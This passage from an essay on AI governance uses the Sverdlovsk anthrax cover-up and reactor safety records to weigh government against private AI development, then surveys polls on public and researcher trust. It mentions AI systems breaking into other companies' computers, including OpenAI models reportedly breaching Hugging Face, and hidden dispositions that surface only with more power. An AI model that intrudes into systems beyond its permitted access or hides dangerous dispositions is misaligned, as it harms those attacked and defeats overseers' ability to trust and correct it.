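In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg) and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated hospital records. The Soviet Union had joined a treaty banning biological weapons, in force since 1975, so an honest explanation would have exposed a serious violation.

The false story lasted 13 years, and some Western scientists found it plausible. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military was responsible. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson then interviewed families and mapped where the victims had been. In 1994 the team reported that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the laboratory, in line with the wind on 2 April. Animals had died of anthrax in villages farther along the same path.

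Secrecy probably increased the number of deaths. People continued to fall ill for about six weeks, and antibiotics can prevent the disease if people take them soon after breathing in spores. Health workers distributed antibiotics and vaccines, but officials could have directed these to the people downwind if they had admitted the release at once.

A private laboratory might also have lied about such an accident, but without the state's help it could not have confiscated the hospitals' records or kept an official explanation in place for 13 years. The lesson applies most clearly to a secret government AI project whose existence or purpose broke an international agreement, and less to an open civilian project in a country with independent courts and newspapers.

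### Which lessons carry over to AI

The percentages in these studies should not be applied to AI. Power generation and water supply are mature industries, where a violation usually means that an operator failed to do what engineers already know how to do. Nobody yet knows how to make a very advanced AI system reliably safe, so a developer's research ability matters more than its compliance with rules. That favours companies for now, because they employ most of the leading researchers. The Navy's record shows that a state can manage a new and dangerous technology with help from private companies. But the Navy had decades to refine similar reactor designs, while AI developers replace their best models within months.

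Safety is harder to measure in AI. Inspectors can count reactor shutdowns or test water for arsenic, but no agreed count of serious AI incidents exists, and developers disclose them unevenly. Small AI failures may also be a poor guide to large ones. Hausman's assumption that fewer minor events mean a lower risk of disaster is reasonable for reactors, where a disaster often begins with a minor fault. But an AI company could eliminate embarrassing mistakes from its products without removing a disposition that appears only when the system has more power.

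Hausman's favourable finding about private reactors comes from an industry with resident inspectors, licences and a regulator that can close a plant. American AI companies face few binding rules, so the finding does not support leaving them unregulated. It does suggest that regulators could use the profit motive to improve safety by making an unsafe model expensive for its developer, for example through a temporary ban on sales. Such a ban would have less effect on a company that was running out of money and had little future income to lose, and almost none on a government laboratory that sold nothing.

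The difficulty of regulating a public body applies to AI better than any of the statistics from other industries, because it comes from politics rather than technology. A civilian agency that tried to stop the Pentagon from training a model would face much the same difficulty as the Environmental Protection Agency does with the Navy. Legal immunity would make the agency's job even harder. A government project would therefore need either an unusually independent supervisor or a leader as exacting as Rickover, and it could not count on finding such a leader.

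The clean-air records also suggest that ownership is a poor predictor of which operators are unsafe. A power plant or hospital that broke the rules one year was about 52 percentage points more likely to be in violation the next, while the effect of public ownership was one point. Part of that difference arises because a single violation can last into the next year. Even so, a developer's past conduct is likely to be a better guide to its safety than whether it is public or private, provided outsiders can see that conduct.

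## Whom the public and AI researchers trust

Few people have time to study an AI developer's safety record. People who are polled about whom they trust with AI probably answer mostly from their general opinions of companies, politicians and scientists. These polls measure trust rather than trustworthiness, but that trust affects which arrangements voters would accept for developing AI.

Pollsters ask whom people trust to develop AI, whom they trust to regulate it, and who should decide whether and how development goes ahead. News reports often merge these three questions, but someone could consistently want companies to build AI, the government to regulate it and scientists to decide when it is safe enough.

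### Opinion before chatbots

For *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Zhang and Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults through the polling company YouGov between 6 and 14 June 2018. They asked how much confidence people had in various bodies to "develop AI in the best interests of the public" and, separately, to "manage the development and use of AI" in those interests. Answers were scored from 0 (no confidence) to 3 (a great deal of confidence).

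In 2018, half of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers to develop AI, compared with 49 per cent for the US military and 44 per cent for technology companies. They rated civilian government well below the military, so they had no single view of "government" as a developer. For managing AI, 41 per cent had at least a fair amount of confidence in technology companies and only 26 per cent in the federal government, but that question did not include the military as an option.

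The military's five-point lead over technology companies could also be due to chance. Each person rated only five of the 15 organizations, so only about 667 people rated each one. The 15-point gap between technology companies and the federal government is too large to be due to chance.

In a survey published in 2021, 524 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences answered a similar question on the same scale. They had high trust in international and scientific organisations to shape AI in the public interest, moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and low trust in national militaries, Chinese technology companies and Facebook. About half the public would have trusted a Pentagon AGI project at that time, but not many of the people it needed to hire would have.

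### Who should build and run it

The closest recent equivalent to the question about developing AI is in a RAND survey of 2,000 American adults from March and April 2025, reported in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026). Respondents chose one of seven answers to a question about increasingly capable AI systems: "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?" The most popular answer was "none of the above". Among those who chose a particular kind of organisation, more than half preferred a public-private or multinational partnership. Private firms and the US government each had moderate support.

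Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion, but some respondents may have meant that they trusted none of the options. The researchers also discuss the answers as views about oversight, although the question was about who should operate the systems.

They then estimated how these choices varied with people's other opinions. The figures below, calculated from their results, show how the odds of choosing each option rather than "none of the above" changed with each extra point on a ten-point scale.

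| Option | More concern about Chinese leadership in AI | More importance given to monitoring AI |
|---|---|---|
| US government | 14% higher | 12% higher |
| Private firms | 11% higher | 9% lower |
| Multinational partnership | No clear difference | 23% higher |
| Public-private partnership | No clear difference | No clear difference |

People who worried about China were more likely to choose either the US government or private firms, so worry about China is little help in deciding which of the two should build AGI.

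Most Americans in a 2025 Gallup survey wanted the United States to develop AI with allies. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that 42 per cent favoured working with a broad coalition of friendly countries, 19 per cent with a few close allies and 14 per cent alone. Democrats were much keener than Republicans on a broad coalition (58 to 30 per cent), but only 19 per cent of Republicans wanted the country to develop AI alone. Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that promotes American technological leadership. The result is mildly encouraging for MacAskill's coalition, though people might like cooperation less if it let foreign leaders switch the AI off.

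The government did much worse in a 2025 poll by the Cicero Institute, a free-market think tank. According to Echo Group, 38 per cent of respondents trusted scientists and researchers most to develop AI, and 6 per cent trusted the government most. Some of the others may also have trusted the government, but less than their first choice.

### Who should regulate it

The Pew Research Center has the best recent American figures on regulation. For *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults between 17 and 23 February 2026 about their confidence in the US government "to regulate use of AI effectively" and in US companies "to develop and use AI responsibly". The table shows the percentage with little or no confidence, with independents counted under the party they lean toward.

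| Institution | Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government | 2024 | 62 | 70 | 54 |
| US government | 2026 | 67 | 61 | 74 |
| US companies | 2024 | 59 | 60 | 59 |
| US companies | 2026 | 59 | 53 | 65 |

Confidence in companies was eight points higher than confidence in the government in 2026, but Pew asked about a different task for each. A respondent might doubt that officials understand AI well enough to regulate it, and also doubt that companies want to behave well. Neither answer would show whether that person would prefer a government laboratory or a private one. Since 67 per cent of adults lacked confidence in the government and 59 per cent lacked confidence in companies, at least 26 per cent must have lacked confidence in both, and the share could be as high as 59 per cent.

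Later polls found similar pessimism. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports a survey of 2,064 adults from 13 to 15 May. Two-thirds thought government policy would certainly or probably fail to ensure that AI was used appropriately. Large majorities also thought AI companies were encouraging its use to gain power and replace workers, though smaller majorities thought the companies also wanted scientific and medical advances.

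According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 27 per cent of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31 per cent in 2025. Among adults under 30 the share fell from 30 to 20 per cent. "Businesses" includes companies that only use AI, such as a bank with a chatbot, as well as developers such as OpenAI, so the result is only a rough guide to trust in frontier developers.

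Despite doubts about the government, few people want each AI company to regulate itself. In the 2025 Gallup survey, 54 per cent wanted the government to write rules for AI companies and 53 per cent wanted companies to write rules together, with some people supporting both. Only 16 per cent wanted each company to write its own. When asked who should test AI systems before release, 72 per cent chose independent experts, 48 per cent chose the government and 37 per cent chose each company.

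*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), which uses a nationally representative 2023 survey, links lower trust in AI companies to more support for regulation. In an experiment reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people chose between hypothetical ways of governing AI, and even those with high trust in technology companies slightly preferred government authority to private authority. Voters can support having a regulator even if they doubt it will do its job well.

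### Who should decide

*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a Bryson Gillette survey of 2,000 American adults conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025, included a question on "who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI". The three leading answers were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, followed by the companies developing the technology. The Future of Life Institute commissioned the survey. The nonprofit called for a pause in training the most powerful models in 2023 and for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025.

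The sponsor's concerns may have affected the answers. Respondents first read reasonably balanced descriptions of advanced AI, which included both its supporters' hopes and its critics' warnings. But they also read that many researchers thought AI could go from expert to superhuman level within months or even weeks, which probably made them more cautious.

Respondents also supported policies that are hard to combine. Just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers proved advanced AI safe, and at least as many supported regulating AI like software. So at least a quarter supported both, even though software companies can usually release a product without first proving it safe. The answers are better evidence of general worry than of support for any particular law.

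Bryson Gillette also tested what people knew about current AI. Companies were the first choice of the 15 per cent with the lowest scores, while the highest scorers preferred international scientific organisations. But frequent users, technology workers and people who considered themselves experts were also relatively open to company involvement, so the results do not clearly show that people trust companies less as they learn more about AI.

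Anthropic's own survey found one of the lowest levels of trust in companies. Futurum Group's *Americans Want AI to Cure Cancer* (2026) reports that only 15 per cent of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. TokenFeed's *Americans trust AI companies less than almost anything else* puts the sample at 51,993 people, surveyed in November and December 2025. The figure is unflattering to AI companies, but it supports the call for regulation made by Anthropic's chief executive.

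Scientists or independent experts came first, or tied for first, in most of the surveys that offered them as a choice. This preference would be hard to satisfy, because universities now rarely produce notable models on their own and few scientific bodies could afford to train one at the frontier. Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey used OpenAI as its example of a nonprofit research organisation, but the following year OpenAI announced that it was restructuring to attract investors.

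### Opinion outside the United States

Trust in governments varies widely between countries. Stanford HAI, drawing on surveys from more than 30 countries, finds that people in Southeast Asia trust their own governments to regulate AI more than people elsewhere do, while North Americans and Europeans are more sceptical. Southeast Asians are also the most optimistic about AI overall, which may partly explain their trust. The region includes one-party states, where some people may hesitate to criticise the government in a survey. High trust in Southeast Asia is little evidence that its governments would develop AI more safely than European ones.

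In Britain, YouGov asked who was mainly to blame when an AI system broke into another company's computers. In every age group, 55 to 58 per cent blamed the AI company, and only 8 per cent of all respondents blamed the government or regulators. About two-thirds wanted companies to be legally liable for damage their systems cause, and a similar share wanted stricter government regulation of AI testing. Like many Americans, they wanted the state to supervise developers, which does not mean they wanted it to develop AI itself.

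### AI researchers since 2021

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports on a newer and much larger survey of researchers. It analyses answers collected between 20 June and 22 July 2024 from 4,260 people who had posted AI papers online. A majority thought the technology industry had too big a role in setting research priorities, and two-thirds thought the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their effects. Respondents were much less enthusiastic about government funding for military AI than for AI in healthcare and education.

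These answers do not show that researchers support a government AGI project. A researcher who resents industry's influence may simply want more money for universities, where most respondents worked. About 11 per cent named malicious use as their single greatest worry, 4 per cent the concentration of power and 3 per cent the profit motive. The final sample included only about 4 per cent of the nearly 100,000 researchers invited, and those who replied may have had stronger opinions than the rest.

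CFR (2026), the American foreign-policy think tank, surveyed 350 policy experts, and almost 70 per cent believed that frontier AI companies would be the most powerful non-state actors by 2035. The experts also named regulatory capture as one of their main concerns. Their answers are mainly forecasts about power, and someone could expect companies to dominate governments without trusting either.

### Why polls cannot settle the question

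Americans' confidence in government regulation of AI depends heavily on who is in the White House. In 2024, under President Biden, Republicans were 16 points more likely than Democrats to lack confidence in it. By February 2026, under Trump, they were 13 points less likely. The change had begun by March 2025, about two months after Trump took office, when his administration had little record on AI. In a Pew survey from that month, cited by The Next Web (2026), 54 per cent of Republicans and 36 per cent of Democrats had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI.

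Some of the change may have been a reasonable response to events. Trump had already revoked Biden's order on AI safety, which gave Democrats who valued the order good reason to lose confidence. Republicans may have gained confidence because they define effective regulation differently. But if the two parties judge the government by different standards, the average of their answers does not measure how well it regulates.

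A government AGI project could easily outlast a presidency. If opinion of the project followed the same pattern, many of its supporters and critics would switch sides after an election, even if the same engineers followed the same safety procedures. A new president could make the project safer or more dangerous, but these opposite shifts in opinion could not both reflect a real change in its safety.

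Attitudes to companies can also change a great deal. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026) reports a survey of 1,002 registered voters conducted from 12 to 15 June. Asked which was the greater threat to the country's future, 52 per cent chose big technology companies and 47 per cent big government, compared with 35 and 58 per cent in 2019. The five-point lead in 2026 could be due to chance, but the change since 2019 is far too large for that. However, voters might have been thinking of social media rather than AGI.

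These polls also predate some of the most relevant events, which gave people new reasons to distrust governments or companies. Pew finished its survey the day before Hegseth threatened Anthropic, and Fox News finished its poll about a month before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

When people report low trust in both governments and companies, it is hard to tell which they would prefer to develop AI. Someone who distrusts companies may want a government project, stricter regulation or no AGI at all, and someone who distrusts the government may still think companies are worse. Advocates of either kind of developer can use the same survey to support their case by quoting only the results that show distrust of the other.

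The polls are more useful for judging what the public would accept. In the 2025 Gallup survey, 80 per cent of Americans, including 88 per cent of Democrats and 79 per cent of Republicans, wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. Only 9 per cent preferred developing AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. A government or company that raced to AGI without outside checks would be going against the wishes of most Democrats and Republicans.
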